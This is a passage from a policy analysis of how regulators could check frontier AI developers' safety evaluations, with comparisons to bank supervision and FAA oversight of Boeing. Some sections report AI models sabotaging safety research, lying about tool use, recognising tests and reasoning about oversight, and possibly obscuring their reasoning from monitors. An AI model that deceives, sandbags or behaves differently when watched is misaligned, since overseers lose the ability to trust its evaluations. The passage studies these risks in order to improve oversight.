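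Other pressures can outweigh the wish to keep a client. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the fees that financially distressed companies paid their auditors and the auditors' willingness to issue a going-concern opinion. They thought fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation kept auditors honest. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, found that auditors became less likely to warn of a coming bankruptcy after a 1995 law made them harder to sue. This finding counts against the FRONTIER Act's proposal to shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

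### Changing who chooses and pays

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. False reports that a plant met the standard fell by about 80 percent, and the plants polluted less.

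The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that random assignment alone would have worked. Checking an AI auditor is also harder than measuring smoke again. But the remedy would be cheap. At $1 million per audit, auditing five developers twice a year would cost $10 million a year, which a levy on the developers could cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for payment models that reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. It notes that in other industries, an auditor getting 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client raises concern. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20 percent from each.

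Random assignment needs several competent auditors. It would do little if only two organisations could do the work, especially if both also wanted voluntary research contracts with the developers. Public licensing could keep out the weakest auditors and those with obvious conflicts of interest. Illinois requires competence and forbids financial ties but does not license auditors. The FRONTIER Act would add licences and an annual report from Congress's own auditors on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

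A regulator could also have the auditor describe the weakness and the evidence for it, and let officials decide what to do about it. This helps little if the law attaches a fixed consequence to the auditor's wording. It would be better for the auditor to report only the facts and for a panel that the developer neither chooses nor pays to grade the weakness. The auditor could still leave out an awkward fact, but the panel could inspect the auditor's working papers, and a second auditor could repeat part of the work.

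## Inconsistent or unreproducible assessment methods

Repeating part of a developer's testing can expose a poor method before the model has harmed anyone. A method can go wrong in four ways: outsiders cannot reproduce the results, the developer changes its tests between models without giving reasons, it loosens a threshold as a model approaches it, or it reports its results accurately but draws a conclusion they do not support. All four have happened in 2025 and 2026, though some cases are clearer than others.

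### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic system cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because these depend on Anthropic's internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer the public. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and reports no explanation from Anthropic.

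Nobody had rerun these tests and got a different result, and a regulator with full access might be able to confirm every figure. But a second party rarely checks test results of any kind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of public test records, covers 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. For 98.2 percent of them, only one party had reported a result. For 180 pairings, both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' contained 16.6 percent of them on average. Academic papers have similar gaps, and only 18.4 percent of those examined in *Frontier Lag* give the date of the evaluation.

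### Tests changed without a reason

The closest documented case involves a commitment to testing rather than a test itself. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards by attacking them. The August version dropped this commitment and said only that xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no clear justification for the change. It also cautions that xAI's internal practice may not have changed, since a company can simplify a public document without doing less.

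Simula describes a smaller example, in which Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Without those details, it is harder to tell whether a new model outscored the last one because it is more capable or because its training data contained more of the test questions.

### Thresholds that move

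Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds and the protections that go with them. On May 14, 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded theft by all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

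Anthropic called the revision minor. According to a critic's summary at the time, the company reasoned that stolen weights add little to the risk from amateur weapon-makers. *Activating ASL-3 protections* also describes applying the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before Anthropic was sure that the model needed it. The timing looks bad but does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Outsiders could not check, because they did not know how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders.

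Clarifying a threshold can also loosen it. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the rate of AI progress, which could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the growth of AI capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the growth of capabilities and said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But this version of the threshold is probably harder to reach because, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) notes, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Within months, people were arguing about whether the company had reached the threshold.

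On May 26, 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A developer could give the same reason for tightening or loosening a threshold. But Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so anyone can check how the wording changed.

Anthropic explained the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy at length. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to act regardless of competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal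 defence of the change, adds that the company had always been free to revise its commitments. A rule that required only an explanation would have allowed this change but caught xAI's much smaller one. Whether Anthropic's explanation is good enough is a matter of judgement.

### Conclusions that do not follow

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing test results that often looked strong, especially in biology and hacking, without explaining why they indicated safety. For example, OpenAI said that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* found no justification for this claim. Within months, these three companies and xAI said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities,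 according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. These statements were about newer models, so they do not prove the earlier conclusions wrong.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on the survey of 16 employees that METR criticised. It partly explained this weak inference in February 2026, when it acknowledged that ruling out that capability now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic was candid, but this did not make the survey more informative.

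A regulator can sometimes spot a doubtful conclusion by reading the developer's report. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card includes a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Simula objects that Anthropic put this result beneath a reassuring headline, and found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anyone can notice the mismatch between the headline and the result, but it takes an expert to decide whether the reassurance was wrong, because a sevenfold increase in a very low rate may still leave it low.

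### How to repeat a test

Of the four faults, unreproducible results are the easiest to measure. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts at planning dangerous laboratory work. A regulator could check the figure in six steps:

1. Obtain the exact model that the developer tested, with the same safeguards switched on or off. The public version may not do. Simula notes that Anthropic added a background measure that weakens its model on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.
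2. Use the same tasks, including any that the developer left out of its published total.
3. Use the same prompts. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format, would have developers make these available and state which prompting strategy produced each score.
4. Allow the same tools and computing budget, because a larger budget alone can raise a score.
5. Score the answers in the same way, starting with the developer's saved answers. If the scores differ even on those, the scoring is at least part of the problem.
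6. Agree on how big a difference will count, before anyone sees the new result.

Scores need particular care when an AI model assigns them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged AI judge on the same answers moved the total score by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2 percent of prompts. A regulator can therefore put some trust in an AI judge's total score, but much less in its result for any one dangerous task.

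Even repeating a procedure exactly will rarely give the same score twice. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most companies' interfaces do not let users hold a model's random choices constant, or do not keep its output stable when the company changes its equipment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that AI agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points between single runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

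Scores on some tests vary far more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of an unchanged 95-task test, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with about 4.7 if every task had the same, independent chance of success. The AI judge wrote new scoring criteria for each run, which added to the variation. The regulator should therefore base its tolerance for a test on repeated runs of that test, not on a textbook formula alone.

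Averaging several runs makes safety scores more consistent. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run result, while the score from nine runs was 0.9 points away. This comparison slightly overstates the reliability of the nine-run score, because the ten-run result includes the same nine runs.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the regulator's rerun of the laboratory test produces 21 successes in 60 attempts instead of 12. The success rate has risen from 20 to 35 percent, which sounds alarming. The usual way to judge whether chance could explain the gap is to divide it by its standard error:

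*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ÷ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of attempts. If nothing has changed, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

| | 60 attempts each | 240 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's result | 12 (20%) | 48 (20%) |
| Regulator's result | 21 (35%) | 84 (35%) |
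| *z* | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Plausible range for the true gap (95% confidence) | −1 to 31 points | 7 to 23 points |
| Chance of detecting a true 15-point gap | 46% | 96% |

The result is inconclusive with 60 attempts, but with 240, chance is a very unlikely explanation for it. The 240 could be four fresh attempts at each of the 60 tasks, because the regulator only wants to know whether the same test gives the same result.

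The results of a small test are hard to disprove. A developer that ran 60 attempts and understated its model's success rate by 15 percentage points would escape detection more than half the time. The law should set a minimum number of attempts, because developers will otherwise have a reason to run few.

The parties also have to settle the statistical method in advance, because each side could otherwise make a reasonable case for the method that favors it. A regulator might argue that it cares only about results that are worse than reported, and so use a one-sided test. At the 5 percent level, the threshold for that test is 1.645, so a *z* of 1.9 would count against the developer. The developer could reply that the formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in a paper cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), warn against such approximations with fewer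 than a few hundred data points. An exact two-sided test gives about a 10 percent probability of so large a gap arising by chance.

A gap can also be real but too small to matter. Suppose the agreed tolerance is 10 points and the measured gap is 15. With 240 attempts, the true gap could be as small as 7, so the regulator could not be confident that the developer had exceeded the tolerance. If the measured gap stayed at 15 points, the regulator would need about 600 attempts on each side to be confident.

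If a regulator repeats 40 independent tests at the 5 percent significance level, about two should fail by chance even if every original result was sound. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. A trigger that automatically revoked permission after any single failure would therefore revoke it for most honest developers.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by 40, which raises the threshold for *z* to about 3.2. This brings the chance of any false alarm back below 5 percent, but with 240 attempts on each side, the test would miss a 15-point gap about three times in ten. It would be better for both the developer and the regulator to rerun any test that fails, and to count the failure only if the gap reappears in the same direction. This also keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, and it would catch the 15-point gap more than 90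 percent of the time.

If a gap between the regulator's results and the developer's is confirmed, the regulator should first demand an explanation, since its own setup may be wrong. If the developer cannot explain the gap, a presumption of revocation would be reasonable. METR's template for safety frameworks includes reproducibility among its standards for testing, so developers that adopted it would have promised reproducible tests.

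### Forecasting behaviour before release

Rerunning a test shows whether its result is stable, but not whether it predicts how a model will behave after release. OpenAI has tried a method that checks such predictions, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader then looks for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool, and the share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

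The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors, both of which had made its method look better against the alternatives than it was. A regulator would have to hold a developer to the forecasts it filed before release.

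OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models, equivalent to forecasting either 15 or about 7 cases when the true number is 10. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate in the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
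| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

Calculator hacking is using a web browser to do arithmetic and presenting this as a search. The large error came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues estimate that without these differences, their worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

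The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 types of forbidden content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall. The simulation's predictions were closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories and were no better on the overall score the researchers chose in advance.

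The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business customers, software developers using the models directly, and chats with attached files. In a separate experiment with coding agents, another model simulated the responses of the agents' tools. A third model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones.

### Whether a missed forecast could be a trigger

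A developer could file its forecasts and its grader with the regulator before release, and the regulator could compare the forecasts with the real rates a few weeks later. This would be one of the most objective triggers, because the final step is arithmetic. It would also be fast, since OpenAI's measurement period for GPT-5.4 ended 21 days after release.

Suppose a law revoked permission whenever a behaviour turned out to be more than five times as common as forecast. GPT-5.4 would have failed on calculator hacking alone, a fairly harmless behaviour that was misforecast mostly because of an engineering fault in the simulation. To avoid this, the rule would need to cover only serious behaviours or require several inaccurate forecasts.

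A rule that penalised only underestimates would also encourage developers to forecast high rates for everything. The researchers' scoring method avoids this. If a developer forecasts a rate *p* and the grader then finds *K* cases in *N* replies, the penalty is −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)). This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a developer gets the lowest penalty on average by forecasting the rate it expects. A regulator could compare the developer's penalty with the one it would have received for copying the previous model's rates. That standard is not trivial, since OpenAI did not beat it for GPT-5.4.

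The developer would still choose the grader, and a lenient grader could make both the forecast and the outcome look good, so the regulator would need people to check a sample of the grader's decisions. The regulator could also run its own rough forecasts without private chats, since using a public collection of old chats instead raised the average error only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

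None of this helps much with rare catastrophes. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. If a million simulated conversations contain no failures, evaluators can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations in a year would still produce about 3,000 failures.

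A larger simulation would not fully solve the problem, because the dangerous conversations may not have happened yet. Few people will have asked an older model for help it could not give. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more risky conversations and correcting for this statistically, but acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal the risks of new abilities. ChatGPT conversations also would not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Repeated bad forecasts would be a fair reason to doubt a developer's other assessments, but good forecasts would be very weak evidence that it can judge the risk of a biological attack.

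### Letting methods improve

Developers should improve their tests, and a trigger that penalized every change would keep bad tests in use. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered stronger. Both changes departed from its stated method but probably improved the assessment.

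A regulator can let developers improve their tests and still be able to compare models. When a developer changes a test, it could run the old and new versions on the same model and file both results. OpenAI did something similar after changing its graders, recalculating GPT-5's old scores to compare them with those of later models. The developer should also file its reason for the change before it sees how the new model performs. After one such comparison, the developer could drop an old test that every model passes.

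The same approach would work for thresholds. A developer that revises a threshold or security standard while testing a model could be required to assess the model under both versions, with the stricter one applying unless the regulator agrees otherwise. The regulator would then not have to judge from the wording alone whether the new version was looser. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to protect Opus 4 against the insiders covered by the old standard or persuade a regulator that this was unnecessary. Like refusing an auditor access, failing to file both results would be an objective trigger suitable for automatic suspension.

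### A repeatable test of the wrong thing

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong ability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, well above human experts. One of these tests was designed to help researchers make models forget hazardous information, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Any competent laboratory could reproduce a model's score on it without learning whether the model would help a novice grow a pathogen.

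*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that, for AI systems that judge people, for instance in hiring, evidence that a measurement is reliable cannot replace evidence that it measures what its users claim. Agreement between several tests is not enough either, because they may share the same flaw. The paper proposes a "validity case", in which an institution states its exact claim, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence falls short, the institution would have to narrow the claim, support it better or withdraw it.

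An AI developer could file such a case for each important test, explaining, for example, why success at a simulated laboratory task predicts success at a real one. Experts would have to judge the argument, so an automatic trigger would be unsuitable. But they could judge it before the developer runs the test, when neither side knows which verdict would suit it.

### Models that recognise tests

Rerunning a test also fails as a check if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, since it will probably do the same again. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones.

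In tests for scheming, which check whether a model will deceive people in pursuit of a goal, GPT-5.2's written reasoning considered how it was being overseen 62 percent of the time, compared with about one case in 800 in real conversations. This gives some cause for concern that the model behaves differently when tested, although recognising a test does not necessarily mean behaving differently in it.

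A regulator could require developers to report how often a model recognises each test as a test, and could reject claims of good behaviour based on tests the model nearly always recognises. Simulated conversations would often be better evidence for such claims. They are less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities, because ordinary users seldom ask for help with weapons, so a model is likely to recognise a set of such requests as a test.

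The regulator would also depend on models continuing to reveal their reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. If oversight appeared less often in the reasoning of a developer's next model, the developer's tests might have become more realistic, or the model might have stopped writing down its suspicions that it was being tested.

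## How fixed rules and discretion have performed in banking and aviation

No regulator has revoked an AI developer's permission to self-assess, so nobody knows from experience which triggers work. Regulators in banking and aviation have used comparable powers for decades. Since 1991, US law has required bank supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls to set levels. The FAA used its almost unlimited discretion to take a delegated power away from Boeing, and later gave it back.

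### How prompt corrective action works

A bank's capital is roughly the recorded value of its assets minus its debts. A bank with $100 million in assets and $95 million in debts has $5 million in capital, so it can lose that much before it becomes insolvent. If it loses more, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, may have to cover the difference.

Bank supervisors once had wide discretion over when to step in. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, supervision neither raised capital nor fixed the underlying problems. GAO thought regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the cases, and it proposed a system of tripwires.

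Later that year, Congress created such a system, called *prompt corrective action*, which sorts banks into five categories. The table gives the levels in force when GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reviewed the system. Regulators have since raised some of them.

| Category | Total capital, weighted for risk | Core capital, weighted for risk | Core capital, unweighted | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
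| **Well capitalised** | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| **Adequately capitalised** | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on taking deposits through brokers |
| **Undercapitalised** | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth. |
| **Significantly undercapitalised** | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Tighter restrictions, including on executives' bonuses |
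| **Critically undercapitalised** | – | – | – | Supervisors must generally close the bank or take it over within 90 days. |

The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted for risk, so a risky loan adds more to the total than a government bond of the same size. A bank falls into one of the undercapitalised categories if it misses the minimum for any of the three ratios. It is critically undercapitalised if its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, is 2 percent of its assets or less, whatever its other ratios. Supervisors keep some discretion, since they can treat a bank as though it were in a lower category if they find its practices unsafe.

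### Whether the rule reduced delay

Supervisors closed banks earlier under the rule, at least as judged by capital, the rule's own measure. Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared the 998 commercial banks that failed between 1986 and 1992 with the 403 that failed between 2007 and 2013. In the quarter before failure, the average bank in the earlier period had capital of about −1.5 percent of its assets, so it was already insolvent on paper. In the later period the average was about 1.5 percent.

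Some evidence also suggests that banks reacted before the rule forced them to. In *Evidence of Improved Monitoring and Insolvency Resolution after FDICIA*, Kane, Bennett and Oshinsky (2008) studied bank examinations from 1984 to 2003 and found that, after the 1991 law, a much larger share of troubled banks looked for a merger partner instead of carrying on until regulators closed them. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and that the rule helps state regulators close a bank when they are under pressure to wait. Supporters of automatic triggers would predict these effects.

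But the rule was supposed to save the insurance fund money, and its record on that is poor. Balla and colleagues found that the FDIC's losses rose from about 14 percent of failed banks' assets in the earlier period to about 24 percent in the later one. Neither the banks' balance sheets nor local economic conditions explained the increase. They do think that the rule, together with higher capital requirements, helped reduce the number of failures, although government rescues in the later period make that effect hard to isolate.

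GAO's 2011 review followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. The median loss was about 28 percent of assets for failed banks that had been subject to the rule and 29 percent for those that had not. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, the rule seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain.

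### A trigger that came too late

A bank's recorded capital falls late because the bank can keep recording a bad loan at close to its full value until someone makes it recognize the loss. Balla and colleagues note that a failed bank's assets are typically worth only 75 to 85 percent of their recorded value in a crisis. Suppose a bank has recorded assets of $100 million that are actually worth $80 million. If supervisors close it when its recorded capital is 2 percent, it owes $98 million and the shortfall is $18 million. If they wait until its recorded capital is −1.5 percent, the shortfall is $21.5 million. Acting on the rule reduces the loss, but most of the loss has already occurred by then.

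Other signs of trouble appeared sooner. GAO found that at the end of 2007, before most of the failures, bad loans made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0 percent at comparable healthy banks. Liquidity and the concentration of a bank's lending also gave one to two years' warning.

Estimates of what earlier closure would have saved depend on how much earlier the banks are assumed to close. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, compared actual closures with a hypothetical stricter regime and estimated that delay in closing 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the total. *History of the Eighties*, the proceedings of an FDIC symposium, concluded that the 1991 rule would have saved relatively little in the 1980s, because in most cases supervisors had restricted troubled banks before the rule would have required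 it. This conflicts with GAO's harsher view of the same supervisors, and suggests that the rule would have mattered most in the minority of cases where they delayed.

The capital figure also depends partly on official judgement. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records on about 10,000 banks, some 550 of which failed between 2000 and 2023. Failing banks' capital fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those points came from corrections to accounts they had already filed. Corrections were most common just after an examination. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its capital downwards and a 2 percent chance of revising it upwards. The objective trigger worked only because examiners had insisted on more honest accounts.

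Even then, only about a quarter of the failing banks received a formal order under the rule. GAO's figures are much higher because it counted every bank whose capital fell far enough, whether or not a published order followed. Correia and colleagues suggest that many banks became critically undercapitalised so shortly before they failed that supervisors had no time to issue an order.

### What supervisors did with their discretion

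A late trigger would have mattered less if supervisors had used their other powers early. They usually knew which banks were in trouble. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and 70 percent of ratings in the last year before failure were 5s. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

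Bank supervisors often took enforcement action late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days, and 28 percent received none until their last 90. Supervisors acted sooner as the financial crisis went on, and for banks that failed after June 2009, these figures fell to about 22 and 8 percent.

Supervisors were also poor at predicting bank failures years in advance. In slides presented in 2026, Correia and colleagues compare how often supervisors' ratings and simple financial measures rank a bank that later fails as riskier than one that survives. Random guessing would score 50 percent. For failures within a year, ratings scored 96 percent and the financial measures 94. For failures four to five years away, ratings scored 66 percent and the financial measures 78. Correia and colleagues call the ratings "reactive,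 rather than proactive".

Neither the capital-based rule nor supervisors' discretion prevented the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023. The rule did not apply because both banks had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had identified numerous concerns at both banks as early as 2018 but never completed an enforcement action. They began one at Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The FDIC expected the two failures to cost about $22.5 billion, according to GAO. In 2011, GAO had recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital, and they did so but added none.

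How quickly a bank closed also depended on who examined it. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal examiners and state ones, who tend to be more lenient. Correia and colleagues used this timetable as a natural experiment, comparing banks due for a federal examination soon after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 with similar banks that were not. Strict supervision early in the crisis raised the chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points, when the average chance was 3.4 percent. It brought closure forward by about 430 days, although that estimate rests on 116 failures and is imprecise. It also cut the cost of each failure by an amount equal to about 9 percent of the bank's assets.

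Lending at the strictly supervised banks grew by 5.8 percentage points less, but leniency may not have been better for the economy. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, a study of the savings and loan crisis, found that lenient states had more lending at first and a deeper slump afterwards.

### Boeing's certificates

Boeing used to issue airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf for the aircraft it built. The certificate is the last step before delivery and confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Airways points out that it does not approve the design. The FAA does that separately, also with much help from Boeing's staff.

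A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs in November 2019, when the grounding had already halted deliveries.

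Official inquiries criticized the FAA's conduct before then. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the model might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had not fully understood the software until after the first crash. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective.

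The FAA had earlier reasons for concern. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and improve its compliance to settle a series of enforcement cases. In 2021 the FAA charged it another $5.4 million for failing to meet the terms of that agreement. During those years the FAA relied on penalties and left Boeing's delegated powers largely unchanged.

The inquiries mostly examined how the design was approved, but the FAA took away a power that concerned finished aircraft. Checking each aircraft made sense while the model was returning to service with new software, but it did not change how Boeing's staff assessed designs. The FAA left Boeing's wider delegation in force and renewed it for three years in May 2025.

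The Boeing 787 is a better example of discretion used in time. In 2022 the FAA stopped Boeing issuing certificates for that model because of production defects, although nobody had died and no rule required the FAA to act. However, Boeing had already halted deliveries while it dealt with the defects, so the FAA was acting on a problem that the company had already recognized.

Taking certification back from Boeing did not guarantee that the FAA would do it better. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. Boeing had built the aircraft while only the FAA could issue certificates for that model, so the FAA must have certified it.

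The FAA gradually returned Boeing's power to issue certificates for new aircraft. Boeing had been without it for almost six years on the 737 MAX and more than three on the 787 when, on September 29, 2025, it and the FAA began issuing certificates for some of these aircraft on alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In July 2026 the FAA reported that findings about production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and it let Boeing issue them for all new aircraft of both models.

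Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors is a clever way to test Boeing's inspections. If the FAA's inspectors had kept finding more defects, the most likely explanation would have been that Boeing's staff were missing or ignoring some. However, the test cannot reveal defects that both sides miss, and Boeing knew when it was being tested. The FAA's announcement gave no figures and did not say how large a difference would have led the agency to keep the power for itself.

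### How sure a regulator needs to be

In both banking and aviation, regulators must balance the risk of acting against a sound firm with the risk of continuing to trust an unsound one. GAO says the right balance for bank triggers depends on how much harm each mistake does, and a short calculation makes this precise.

Let *p* be the probability that a developer's assessments are unsound, *F* the cost to society of revoking permission wrongly, and *M* the cost of relying on the assessments wrongly. Revoking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and continuing to rely on the developer has an expected cost of *pM*. Revocation is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

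*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If wrongly revoking permission and wrongly relying on the developer's assessments do equal harm, the regulator should revoke when the assessments are more likely than not to be unsound. If wrongful reliance does nine times as much harm, the regulator should revoke when the chance that they are unsound exceeds 10 percent.

A low threshold can justify automatic action on weak evidence. Suppose a trigger fires for 100 developers over many years, and only 12 of them have unsound assessments. Let *F* be the harm from wrongly revoking a permission, and *M* the harm from leaving one in place when the developer's assessments are unsound. Revoking all 100 permissions would be wrong 88 times and do 88*F* of harm. Leaving them all in place would do 12*M* of harm, which is 108*F* if *M* is nine times *F*. The trigger is therefore worth having even though it is usually wrong,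 unless a review could tell the 12 from the 88 quickly enough to prevent the harm.

The banking figures show how much the choice of trigger matters. According to Correia and colleagues, a model based on examiners' ratings can catch about 75 percent of failures a year ahead with a false alarm rate below 1 percent, or close to 90 percent of failures with a rate of around 5 percent. Only about 0.3 percent of the quarterly observations in their data preceded a failure within the year. An alarm from the stricter version would therefore mean at least an 18 percent chance of failure, and one from the looser version only about 5 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, a supervisor should act on the first and ignore the second. (The ratings look a little better here than they deserve, because the supervisors who give them also help decide which banks close.)

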